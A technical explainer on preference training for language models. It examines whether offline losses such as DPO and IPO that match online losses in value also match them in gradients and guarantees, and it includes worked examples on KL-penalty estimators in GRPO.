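# Whether offline preference losses that match online losses also match their gradients and guarantees

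## Offline and online preference training, and what it means for two losses to match

Preference training adjusts a language model towards the answers people prefer. It comes after pre-training on a large body of text and, usually, after training the model to imitate good answers. A person, or another model standing in for a person, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In offline training, developers collect these comparisons once and train on the stored set. In online training, they keep drawing new answers from the model as it changes and have those compared. Both methods lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the comparisons. The offline and online losses look almost the same when written out, and researchers have shown that they agree in various senses, but this doesn't settle whether the two procedures train the model alike.

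### Policies, preferences and the target objective

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The model is therefore a policy, π(y|x), which gives the probability of response y to prompt x. π_θ is the policy being trained, and its parameters θ are the model's weights. Training penalises π_θ for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is normally the model before preference training.

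A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one is preferred. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other recommends telling the professor that the student was busy. Annotators prefer the apology.

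To turn such labels into something a model can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a reward r(x, y), and the chance that y₁ beats y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a gap of 4 gives about 98%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change any prediction.

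The target objective is the expected true reward minus a penalty for drifting:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y ∼ π(·|x).

The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses, and β sets how strongly J penalizes drift from π_ref. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to the comparisons and then raises J with a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps generating responses from the current policy.

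### From the objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a method that skips both the reward model and the generation. Its derivation takes four steps.

1. Solve for the best policy. For a fixed reward, J equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from π to one particular distribution, so J is highest when π is that distribution: π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Here Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference finds two responses equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.4 and β is 0.1, the best policy gives the better one e⁴, or about 55, times the probability of the other.

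2. Invert the formula for the reward: r(x, y) = β log( π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response.

3. Substitute into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is the chance of a preference written purely in terms of π⋆ and π_ref.

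4. Put the trainable policy π_θ where π⋆ stood, and choose θ to make the recorded labels as likely as possible.

Write m for the margin, which is β times the difference between the log-probability ratios of the winner y_w and the loser y_l:

m = β [ log π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ].

The DPO loss is then the average over the dataset D of a logistic function of the margin:

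L_DPO(θ) = E_D[ −log σ(m) ].

Rafailov and colleagues wrote that the RLHF objective "can be optimized exactly with a simple binary cross-entropy objective". Given their assumptions, this is correct about the best policy. But the expectation in J is over responses sampled from π, while the expectation in L_DPO is over a fixed dataset, and the derivation makes this switch at step 4 without comment. Steps 1 to 3 concern π⋆ and hold for any pair of responses, whatever their source, but they don't describe a policy that has not yet reached π⋆.

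### One pair in numbers

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives the polite reply about the late assignment a log-probability of −40 and the curt one −38 (shorter replies tend to be likelier). After some training, the policy gives them −37 and −39. The log-ratios are +3 and −1, their difference is 4, and the margin is 0.4. The model's implied probability that the polite reply is preferred is σ(0.4), about 0.60, and the loss on this pair is −log σ(0.4), about 0.513. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the loss was log 2, about 0.693.

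The gradient has a simple form. Call the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to θ its score; a small step along the score makes the response likelier. Then

∇L_DPO(θ) = −E_D[ β σ(−m) · ( score of y_w − score of y_l ) ].

A gradient descent step therefore raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with weight βσ(−m). For this pair the weight is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.040. It was 0.050 at the start, and it would be 0.060 if the policy ranked the pair incorrectly with a margin of −0.4.

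IPO uses the same margin in a squared loss. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed it because the logistic loss never stops falling as the margin grows. If annotators always prefer one response to another, DPO drives the loser's probability to zero however large β is. Their loss has a floor at a finite margin:

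L_IPO(θ) = E_D[ (m/β − 1/(2β))² ].

IPO's loss pulls each pair's margin towards one half. In the IPO paper's example of two responses, a uniform reference and a unanimous preference, DPO puts all the probability on the winner, while IPO gives it a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 for β = 1. IPO's target also differs slightly from J. It replaces the reward with a response's chance of beating a response from the distribution that produced the data, so the target depends on where the stored responses came from.

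| Margin | DPO loss | DPO weight | IPO loss | IPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.913 | 0.060 | 81 | 18 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.040 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.437 | 0.035 | 1 | −2 |

The table uses β = 0.1, and "weight" means the multiplier on the winner's score minus the loser's in a gradient descent step. The IPO loss is the same at margins of 0.4 and 0.6, but the steps point in opposite directions.

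Both losses depend only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the policy had moved to log-ratios of −1 and −5, the margin would still be 0.4 and the DPO loss 0.513, but the polite reply would be less likely than under the reference. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a known behaviour of DPO in which both responses lose probability, the rejected one more than the chosen one, and the lost probability may go to responses outside the dataset. He suggests this as one possible reason online methods can do better.

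### Where the pairs come from

Neither formula specifies where the pairs come from. The DPO recipe was to sample responses from the reference policy, have people label them, and then train without generating more. In practice, many developers reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, distinguish offline, iterative and online training by s, the number of parameter updates between the moments when the model that generates responses receives the latest weights. The loss formula is the same for all three. Offline training has s = ∞ because the generator never receives updated weights, and fully online training has s = 1. Iterative training falls between them. It generates a batch of pairs from the current policy, trains on that batch for a while, then generates another.

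Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the standard online version in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each step, the current model writes two responses to a prompt, a second language model picks the better one, and the trainer takes one gradient step on the DPO loss (or a related loss such as IPO) for that pair. Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer*, part of a widely used open-source library, implements this method.

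### Three objectives that share a name

"The online loss" can mean any of three things, and much of the confusion about matching comes from sliding between them.

One is the target objective J, with its sign flipped so that lower is better, and it doesn't involve pairs. The parameters affect J through which responses the policy samples. The KL term also contains log π_θ, but the gradient of that logarithm averages to zero under the policy.

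Let L(θ; φ) be the average DPO loss of policy π_θ on labelled pairs sampled from policy π_φ. The offline loss is L(θ; φ) with φ fixed at whatever produced the data. Training on the frozen-sampler loss sets φ to the current parameters before each step, then takes the gradient with respect to θ while holding φ fixed. The self-sampled loss is L(θ; θ), differentiated through both arguments, so its gradient has an extra term for how changing θ changes the sampled pairs.

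In practice, online DPO uses the frozen-sampler loss. Guo and colleagues state that θ enters both the sampling and the loss, but they apply a stop-gradient to the sampling and the annotation, so both are treated as constant when differentiating. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, define online IPO the same way. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, argue that this leaves out a real dependence, and they train on the self-sampled loss instead. They maximise an objective they call J, which is not the J defined above. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) writes SAIL's objective with a minus sign, as a loss.

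The difference can change which policy counts as better, as a case with only two possible responses shows. Let the reference find A and B equally likely, let A's reward exceed B's by 0.4, and let β = 0.1. J is highest when the policy gives A a probability of 0.982. At that policy the frozen-sampler gradient is zero, because the margin equals the reward gap; Calandriello and colleagues prove in general that under the Bradley–Terry model the RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO. A policy that gives A a probability of only 0.88 is worse by J, at 0.320 against 0.333 (counting B's reward as zero), but better by the self-sampled loss, at 0.6901 against 0.6925, even though both objectives are called "online". This happens because a policy that nearly always writes A mostly produces pairs of identical responses. Such a pair has a loss of log 2 under any policy, and the self-sampled loss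 falls when θ makes those pairs rarer.

For the same reason, each theorem covers only one objective. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the self-sampled objective for log-linear policies, roughly the case where only a model's last layer is trained. Under a further condition on the policy's scores, its guarantee of strong concavity holds only where β times the distance from the starting parameters is below about 0.174, which is a distance of 1.74 when β = 0.1. Strong concavity gives the objective a single peak that gradient ascent can find reliably. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), which deals with ranked lists instead of pairs, analyses the offline and online settings separately, and its convexity result is for the offline objective.

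### Six meanings of "match"

The claim that an offline loss matches an online one could mean any of the following. The meanings are listed roughly from weak to strong, though some are different from their neighbours rather than stronger.

1. The two losses have equal values at one θ. This can be worth nothing at all. When the policy equals the reference every margin is zero, so the DPO loss is log 2 on every dataset there is, including one with all its labels reversed.

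2. The values lie within some small ε of each other over a region of θ. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) contains a result in this spirit for a whole family of offline losses. Near a margin of zero each of them is close to a quadratic, and so resembles IPO. For DPO the quadratic is log 2 − m/2 + m²/8. At m = 0.4 it differs from the true loss by about 0.0001. At m = 4 it gives 0.693 where the true loss is 0.018. The quadratic also has its lowest point at m = 2, and the logistic loss has no lowest point. That comparison is between loss functions on the same data; a comparison between data sources has the same form and depends on its region in the same way.

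3. The losses have the same minimisers. This is what Calandriello and colleagues mean when they call DPO mathematically equivalent to RLHF. It concerns the destination, holds under conditions on the data and the model class, and leaves open how a policy that is somewhere else will move.

4. The gradients are equal at the current policy, perhaps up to a positive factor. If the stored pairs came from π_ref and training starts at π_ref, the first offline DPO step has the same expected direction as the first frozen-sampler step, provided the same annotators label both. With a dataset that other models wrote, even this can fail.

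5. The gradients are equal at every policy along the training path. This asks for a good deal more, because the path moves and stored data do not. After the first step the online sampler is π_θ and the offline sampler is still π_ref. Guo and colleagues separate the two troubles as an initial distribution shift, present when the dataset came from elsewhere, and a gradual one that grows during training.

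6. The two procedures have the same long-run result: the same final policy, the same J, or the same benchmark score. Equal gradients all along the path, from one starting point and with the same step sizes, would deliver this, but it can also come about without them. In the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO that refreshed its generator every 100 updates scored 58.9% on the Math500 test and fully online DPO scored 58.7%, well within the noise. Those runs trained on different responses. Speed can differ as well: with exact gradients, according to *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, DPO converges linearly when pairs come from a uniform sampler and quadratically with the online sampler that the paper proposes.

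If two losses are equal at every θ in an open set (a region with some room in every direction around each point), then their gradients are also equal there, because the values near a point determine the gradient at that point. The same is true if the losses differ by a constant. Papers make weaker claims, such as that two losses are within a tolerance of each other, match on one fixed dataset, share a minimiser, or lead to tied benchmark results.

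The frozen-sampler loss L(θ; φ), evaluated with φ set to the current θ, has the same value as the self-sampled loss L(θ; θ) at every θ, so a plot of the two over a training run would show a single curve. Their gradients differ because the frozen-sampler gradient is taken with φ held fixed, and with φ fixed the two losses agree only at θ = φ. The frozen-sampler loss is therefore not a counterexample to the rule that losses equal at every θ have equal gradients.

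When an offline preference loss matches an online one in value, minimiser or score, does training on it also follow the online gradient and have the online guarantee?

Offline training costs less, which is one reason to hope that losses that match also have matching gradients and guarantees. It needs no generation while it runs, and a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once in advance, which halves peak memory according to Lambert. In most of their online and semi-online runs, Lanchantin and colleagues used 8 high-end processors only to generate responses, in addition to the 32 used for training. A team that wrongly assumes the two methods are equivalent saves money but relies on results that were not shown for its model. Evidence from online training that a model stays within safe behaviour, or that its answers keep improving, covers the responses sampled and corrected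 during that training. A model trained offline to the same loss value may never have had those responses corrected, so the team would have to test it separately.

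## What close loss values do and do not imply about gradients

Take any smooth loss f with one parameter θ and add a small, fast wave to it:

g(θ) = f(θ) + ε · sin(θ/ε²).

The two losses never differ by more than ε, but their slopes differ by (1/ε) · cos(θ/ε²), which can be as large as 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, the values are within 0.01 of each other at every θ, while the slopes can differ by up to 100. Reducing ε to 0.001 brings the values ten times closer but lets the slopes differ by up to 1,000.

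Suppose f is the DPO loss on a single pair and θ is the margin. At a margin of zero, f has a slope of −0.5, so a gradient descent step raises the margin, as it should. The slope of g there is 99.5, so a step lowers the margin. Near zero, g slopes the wrong way at about half of all points. It also has a local minimum about every 0.0006, so gradient descent with steps small enough to follow the curve would stop almost where it started.

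Nobody would train on g, but it shows that a bound on the difference between two losses' values, however small, doesn't by itself bound the difference between their gradients. Any proof that close values give close gradients therefore needs a further assumption.

Developers usually have loss values at only a few checkpoints, which is less information than a bound at every θ. The losses f and g are equal wherever θ is a multiple of πε², but their slopes at those points differ by the full 1/ε. Even if a plot shows two losses coinciding at every step of a run, it determines only the component of the gradient difference along the run's path. For a model with a billion parameters, the plot gives no information about the other 999,999,999 components.

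Averaging the loss over a dataset discards still more information about the gradient. Suppose two datasets have no responses in common, and a policy has a margin of 0.4 on every pair in both. The DPO loss is then 0.513 on each dataset. But the gradients combine the scores of different responses, such as apologetic emails in one dataset and cake recipes in the other, so the equal losses don't imply any relation between the gradients.

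### What smoothness adds

The wave does its damage by bending very sharply, so a limit on bending is the natural thing to assume. Let h be the difference between two losses, with |h| ≤ ε. Suppose also that the gradient of h is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that moving θ a distance d changes ∇h by at most L·d. (L on its own is this constant; L(θ; φ) is still the average DPO loss.) Then

‖∇h(θ)‖ ≤ 2√(Lε).

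The proof takes one imaginary gradient descent step on h, of size 1/L. The descent lemma, a standard inequality for functions with a Lipschitz gradient, gives

h(θ − ∇h(θ)/L) ≤ h(θ) − ‖∇h(θ)‖²/(2L).

So the step lowers h by at least ‖∇h(θ)‖²/(2L). But h stays between −ε and ε, so it can't fall by more than 2ε. Therefore ‖∇h(θ)‖² ≤ 4Lε.

For ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 if L = 1 and 2 if L = 100. In the wave example, L is 1/ε³, or one million, so the bound is 200, while the true maximum gradient difference is 100. Because the bound scales with the square root of ε, guaranteeing gradients within 0.01 of each other when L = 1 requires the values to agree within 0.000025.

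The proof compares h at θ with h at another point, so closeness at θ alone isn't enough. Both assumptions holding in a ball of radius 2√(ε/L) around θ is sufficient. For ε = 0.01, that radius is 0.2 when L = 1 and 0.02 when L = 100. If the assumptions hold only within a smaller distance r, a step of length r gives the weaker bound 2ε/r + Lr/2. This bound goes to infinity as r shrinks to zero, so the argument gives no finite bound when the losses are known to match only at a single checkpoint.

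For one parameter, this is a case of the Landau–Kolmogorov inequality, which bounds a function's first derivative by a constant times √(M₀M₂), where M₀ and M₂ are the largest absolute values of the function and its second derivative. The best possible constant is 2 on a half-line and √2 on the whole line. The proof above uses a step in only one direction and gives 2. Comparing a forward step with a backward step improves the bound to √(2Lε), or about 0.14 and 1.4 in the two numerical cases. Because these constants are the best possible, no proof can remove the square root.

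Whether a gap of 0.2 is small depends on the size of the gradients. In the earlier example, the prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, the reference model assigns them equal probability, and β = 0.1. The DPO gradient with respect to θ, the log-odds log π(A)/π(B), can't exceed 0.1, so two losses whose gradients differ by 0.2 could have gradients in opposite directions. But L is also small, because the margin is βθ and the second derivative of the DPO loss is at most β²/4 = 0.0025. If two DPO losses on different data stay within 0.01 of each other for four units of log-odds on either side of θ, their gradients at θ differ by at most 0.01. This bound is useful because the DPO gradient on a pair is 0.05 at the start of training.

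So close values over a wide region do carry real information when the model is smooth. For a large network L is generally unknown, and the most sharply curved direction determines it. The bound is also most useful where it's least needed. A small step along the offline gradient lowers the online loss whenever the online gradient is longer than the gap between them. Near an online optimum the online gradient shrinks to zero and 2√(Lε) doesn't, so there the offline step can point anywhere. (How such errors add up over many updates is a separate problem.)

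### What close values guarantee about the best policy

Close values do give one thing without any assumption about gradients. Let F be the online loss and G the offline loss, and suppose that they are within ε of each other for every policy. Let π_F and π_G be their minimisers. Then

F(π_G) ≤ G(π_G) + ε ≤ G(π_F) + ε ≤ F(π_F) + 2ε.

The first and last inequalities hold because the two losses are close in value, and the middle one holds because no policy has a lower G than π_G. The offline minimiser is therefore within 2ε of optimal for the online loss. If the optimiser returns a policy whose offline loss is δ above the minimum, the bound becomes 2ε + δ.

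This applies even to the wave. If f has a lowest point and ε = 0.01, the value of f at the lowest point of g is within 0.02 of f's minimum. But gradient descent on g would rarely find that point, because it would stop in one of the thousands of shallow dips along the way. The theorem only covers policies that minimise G or nearly do.

Two policies can also both be near-optimal in value and still behave differently. In the two-response case with a reward gap of 0.4, a policy that writes the worse response 1.8% of the time and one that writes it 12% of the time differ by only 0.013 on J.

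The most important assumption is that the losses are close for every policy. Strictly, the proof uses closeness only at π_F and π_G, but these policies are unknown before training, and the purpose of training is to find π_F. A comparison on a fixed dataset usually covers the reference policy, where every DPO loss is log 2 anyway, and perhaps some checkpoints near it.

We can work out the two-response case exactly. Suppose the stored pairs come from the reference and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the reward gap of 0.4.

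| Log-odds of A | Offline loss | Online loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the reference) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 4 (the best policy by J) | 0.683 | 0.692 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 2.353 | 0.693 | 1.660 |

"Online loss" refers to both the frozen-sampler and self-sampled versions, since their values are equal. A developer who looked only between the first two rows would report that the online and offline losses match within 0.01. At log-odds of 100, the policy almost always writes A. Its own pairs then consist of A twice, at a loss of log 2, while the stored pairs still contain B. Some of their labels prefer B, which gives a policy this confident in A a very high loss. The offline loss keeps growing as the log-odds rise, so no finite ε bounds the difference between the losses for every policy. This dataset contains every possible response, but a real one lacks most of the responses that a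 policy could write, which creates a further gap between the losses.

Training selects policies for low offline loss, so it favours policies whose offline loss understates their online loss. If the two losses match at policies that were not selected this way, that is only weak evidence that they will match at the policy training selects.

### The KL penalty: right value, wrong gradient

RLHF has its own documented case of losses with matching values and different gradients. It concerns the penalty β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) in the target objective. The exact KL is a sum over every possible response, so trainers estimate it from samples. For a response y drawn from the policy, write u = π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x). Three estimators are in common use:

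- k1 = −log u
- k2 = ½ (log u)²
- k3 = u − 1 − log u

The estimators k1, k2 and k3 come from a blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020). The average of k1 is exactly the KL, but single samples are noisy and often negative, although the KL itself never is. k2 is never negative and much less noisy, but its average is wrong. k3 adds u − 1 to k1. This term averages zero under the policy, so the average of k3 is still exactly the KL, and the term tends to cancel the noise in k1. Schulman tested the three on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the KL, and that of k2 and k3 was 1.42 times. With a true KL of 0.5, the average of k2 was off by 25%. The post concludes that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" than k2. It covers only measuring the KL, which it describes as often just a diagnostic, and does not discuss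 gradients.

Trainers later began to put these formulas into the loss and differentiate them. The best-known example is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the reinforcement learning method behind the DeepSeek-R1 model. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores each response relative to the others, and adds k3 to the loss as its KL penalty. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces that choice to the post's description of k3 as unbiased, and calls it a category error to infer that a good estimator makes a good loss.

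The two-response case can be used to check this. Let the policy be (0.8, 0.2) and the reference uniform, with θ the log-odds of A as before. The score of A is 0.2 and the score of B is −0.8. The true KL is 0.8 · log 1.6 + 0.2 · log 0.4 = 0.193. Its gradient is the average of the log-ratio times the score, 0.8 · 0.470 · 0.2 + 0.2 · (−0.916) · (−0.8) = 0.222. This is positive, so gradient descent on the true KL lowers θ and moves the policy back towards the reference.

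| | Value on A | Value on B | Average value | Average gradient as a loss | Average gradient as a reward penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |
| True KL | | | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

"As a loss" means the trainer differentiates the formula on the sampled responses. "As a reward penalty" means the trainer subtracts β times the estimate from the reward as a plain number, and the policy-gradient method then multiplies that number by the response's score. The older RLHF method uses k1 as a reward penalty.

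When k1 is used as a loss, its average value is exactly right, but its average gradient is zero. Only log π_θ(y) depends on θ, so the gradient on each sample is that sample's score, which doesn't depend on the reference and averages to zero under the policy. k3 also has the right average value, but its gradient of 0.300 is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). k2 has the wrong average value but the right gradient, so choosing among the three by their accuracy as estimates would rule out the only one that works as a loss.

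Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, prove all three results in general and explain them by splitting the gradient into two parts. The KL depends on θ through both the formula inside the average and the distribution the samples come from. Automatic differentiation of the formula gives only the first part. The two parts are 0.300 and −0.078 for k3, and 0 and 0.222 for k1, so the total is 0.222 in both cases.

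As with the frozen-sampler loss, k1 used as a loss can equal the true KL at every θ and still have a different gradient, because the trainer holds the sampling policy π_φ fixed when differentiating. As a function of θ, the average of k1 over samples from π_φ is

KL(π_φ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_φ ‖ π_θ).

The frozen average equals the true KL at θ = φ, but the frozen average peaks there, so its slope is zero. If φ is the policy (0.8, 0.2) and θ moves from there to (0.7, 0.3), the true KL falls to 0.082, while the frozen average falls only to 0.167.

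Tang and Munos also consider the family k1 + λ(u − 1), which contains k1 at λ = 0 and k3 at λ = 1. Every member has the same average value. When a member is used as a loss, its gradient is λ times the gradient of the reversed KL, so in the example it is 0.600 for λ = 2 and −0.300 for λ = −1. At λ = −1, the term meant as a penalty drives the policy away from the reference. Gradients can therefore differ widely even when the average values are equal, without the gap of ε that the oscillating loss required.

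Using k3 in the loss also changes the best policy when there is a reward. Gradient descent on the reversed KL alone still leads to π_ref, so a test without rewards would not reveal the change. In the two-response case with a reward gap of 0.4 and β = 0.1, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.982 under the true penalty and 0.890 under the reversed one.

### What the estimators did in training

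Training with k1 as a loss went much as expected from its zero gradient. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on fresh samples with β = 0.5. Over 200 steps, the run with k1 in the loss was nearly indistinguishable from a run with no KL penalty.

A gradient that averages zero is still noisy in every batch, and the noise can harm training. In an experiment with 100 possible responses, Tang and Munos found that descending on k1 made the KL rise, probably because the parameters drifted at random. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on MATH, a set of competition problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k1 in the loss, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became unstable at every value of β except 0.1. Qwen2.5-7B was more stable, and in its stable runs it performed about as well as with no penalty.

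The error in k3 matters more the further the policy is from the reference. Close to the reference, the two directions of the KL are nearly equal. At a policy of (0.55, 0.45), the true gradient is 0.0497 and the k3 gradient is 0.0500. This fits what Tang and Munos found when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH. The model reached similar rewards at a given KL with k3 in the loss as with the correct gradient, and they suggest that the low KL is the reason. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them, starting far from the target. The correct gradient, even in a per-token version, reduced the KL steadily, while k3 made little progress.

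k3 is also erratic when the policy is far from the reference. Suppose the policy gives A a probability of 0.982. Then 86% of groups of eight samples contain no B. In those groups, k3 multiplies the score by 0.49 where the correct weight is 0.68, so the penalty looks too weak. When a B does appear, k3 multiplies its score by −26.8 where the correct weight is −3.3. Liu and colleagues describe the same two failures in general terms. In their training runs, k2 held the model closer to the reference than k3 did, with less variation in the rewards. Both penalised runs earned less training reward than the unpenalised run, so these results are evidence that k2 regularises better, but not that it improves mathematical performance.

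Putting k3 in the reward is worse than putting it in the loss. Shah and colleagues saw partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, in both models, and they suggest high bias and variance as the cause. The −0.078 in the last column of the table of estimators has the wrong sign, which suggests a more specific cause. k3 is largest for responses that the policy gives much less often than the reference does, so subtracting it from the reward penalizes those responses when they appear and makes them even rarer.

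The best results in that study came from k1 in the reward, the only one of its four configurations with the right average gradient. Compared with k3 in the loss at β = 0.05, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores, in relative terms, by an average of 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions and by 6.21% on mathematics. Llama improved more on mathematics (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%). These gains support using the correct gradient, but the comparison changes several things at once. The same β can restrain the model by different amounts when the gradients differ, and lower β gave higher scores in both configurations. The two configurations also differ in how they treat a response as a sequence of tokens.

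Summing KL estimates over tokens is a second way to get the right value and the wrong gradient. The KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs at each token, so the sum of the estimates has the right value. But differentiating each token's term separately misses how early tokens affect later terms by changing the text that follows. Tang and Munos found that the full sequence gradient lowered the KL faster than the best token-level version in the imitation experiment.

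*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores the missing part of the gradient by penalizing each token for the log-ratios of all the tokens after it as well as its own. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, this raised the chance of solving a problem from the 2024 AIME (an American mathematics competition) within 16 attempts to 63.9%, from 51.3% with the usual penalty in the loss and 53.1% with no penalty. On the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, the more faithful gradient did worse on the same test, scoring 41.1% against 46.5% with the usual penalty.

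Yao and colleagues also report that putting the KL penalty in the reward made training collapse in all three of their models. This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, but the difference probably comes from reward normalization. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, only the KL term varies, so the division cancels β completely and a penalty meant to be slight takes full effect. In their MATH runs, Shah and colleagues subtracted an average of the other responses' rewards but didn't divide. Using k1 in the reward can therefore give a correct gradient in one trainer and a badly distorted one in another.

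All the gradients so far are for samples from the current policy. Suppose instead that the policy has reached (0.8, 0.2) but the samples still come from the uniform reference, as stored data would. Then k2 as a loss has a gradient of 0.414 instead of 0.222. k1 as a loss, which was merely useless on fresh samples, has a gradient of −0.300 and now pushes the policy away from the reference. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* derives the weights that each version of the penalty needs when the samples come from another policy, and finds that GRPO's KL term lacks the correct weight. A biased gradient can still be useful in practice. When Shah and colleagues let the model generating the samples lag behind the one being trained, training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, although both give biased gradients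 in that setting.

It is easy to build an estimator with both the right value and the right gradient on fresh samples. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) multiplies k3 by π_θ(y) divided by a copy of itself that the software treats as a constant. This factor always equals 1, so the value doesn't change, but the factor's gradient is the score, which supplies the part that plain differentiation misses. In the two-response example, this changes the gradient from 0.300 to 0.222.

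Zhang and Ba's experiments also suggest that the correct gradient does not always produce the best model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine and tested it on seven datasets. Their estimators compute the KL exactly over the most likely tokens and sample the rest, and have unbiased values and gradients for whichever direction they target. Average accuracy was 42.3% with the reversed KL, the direction k3 follows by accident, and 36.4% with the KL in J. They attribute the difference to the reversed KL keeping the model's outputs more varied.

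Adding one more term to the loss closed the gap. The term is the total probability of the most likely tokens minus a copy of that number that is treated as a constant when taking the gradient. It is zero at every θ, so it doesn't change the value of the loss, but its gradient isn't zero, and descending it moves probability from the most likely tokens to the others. With this term, the average accuracy rose from 36.4% to 42.5%.

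## When offline and online training have the same best policy

When researchers call DPO and RLHF equivalent, they usually mean that the two have the same best policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under idealised assumptions, offline and online preference training have exactly the same set of optima, however few comparisons the dataset contains and however poorly it covers the possible responses. The main condition is that policies and reward models come from the same class of functions. This is a natural starting assumption for language models, because developers usually build a reward model from the same network, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single score.

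In this theorem, "online" means RLHF with a reward model trained only on the stored comparisons. Nobody labels the policy's new responses, so both methods get all their human feedback from the same stored pairs.

### The argument

The proof is simplest with β = 1 and a uniform reference, where the KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus that rewards spreading probability over many responses.

1. Every policy is also a reward model. Take the reward of a response to be its log-probability, r(y) = log π(y|x). The theorem assumes that the available reward models are exactly the functions that arise in this way.

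2. The offline method chooses the policy whose log-probabilities make the recorded labels most likely under the Bradley–Terry model. The first stage of RLHF chooses the reward model that makes the same labels most likely. Both maximise the same function over the same set, so they have the same maximisers.

3. The second stage of RLHF maximises expected reward plus entropy. As in the DPO derivation, this equals a constant minus KL(π ‖ p), where p is proportional to exp(r).

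4. If the first stage returned r = log π̃ for some policy π̃, then exp(r) is π̃ itself. The KL divergence is zero at π = π̃, and π̃ is in the policy class, so the second stage returns π̃, which the offline method had already found.

The argument relies on these assumptions:

- The reward class and the policy class represent the same functions.
- Both methods find exact optima.
- Both fit the same stored comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry likelihood. The annotators themselves need not follow that model.
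- The reference is uniform. For any other reference, the proof needs realisability: the policy class must contain the policies that would minimise the losses if every policy were allowed.

### What equal optima leave open

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and −1. The reference is uniform and β = 1, so the best policy by J is (0.574, 0.348, 0.078). Suppose also, for now, that the stored pairs are independent draws from the reference with Bradley–Terry labels, so they compare all three responses with each other. The offline DPO loss then has its minimum at this policy, and the frozen-sampler gradient of online DPO is also zero there.

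Elsewhere the two gradients differ. One example is the policy (0.06, 0.03, 0.91), which nearly always generates the worst response, C. The parameters θ are the three logits, the numbers that a softmax turns into probabilities. A gradient descent step on the offline loss changes the logits in the direction (0.172, 0.184, −0.357), while a step on the online DPO loss changes them in the direction (0.089, 0.043, −0.132). Both steps lower C's logit, but the online step raises A's about twice as much as B's, while the offline step raises B's slightly more than A's. This is because the stored data contain as many comparisons of B with C as of A with C, whereas the current policy generates A twice as often as B. Both runs would eventually reach the same policy, but stopping them early would give two different models.

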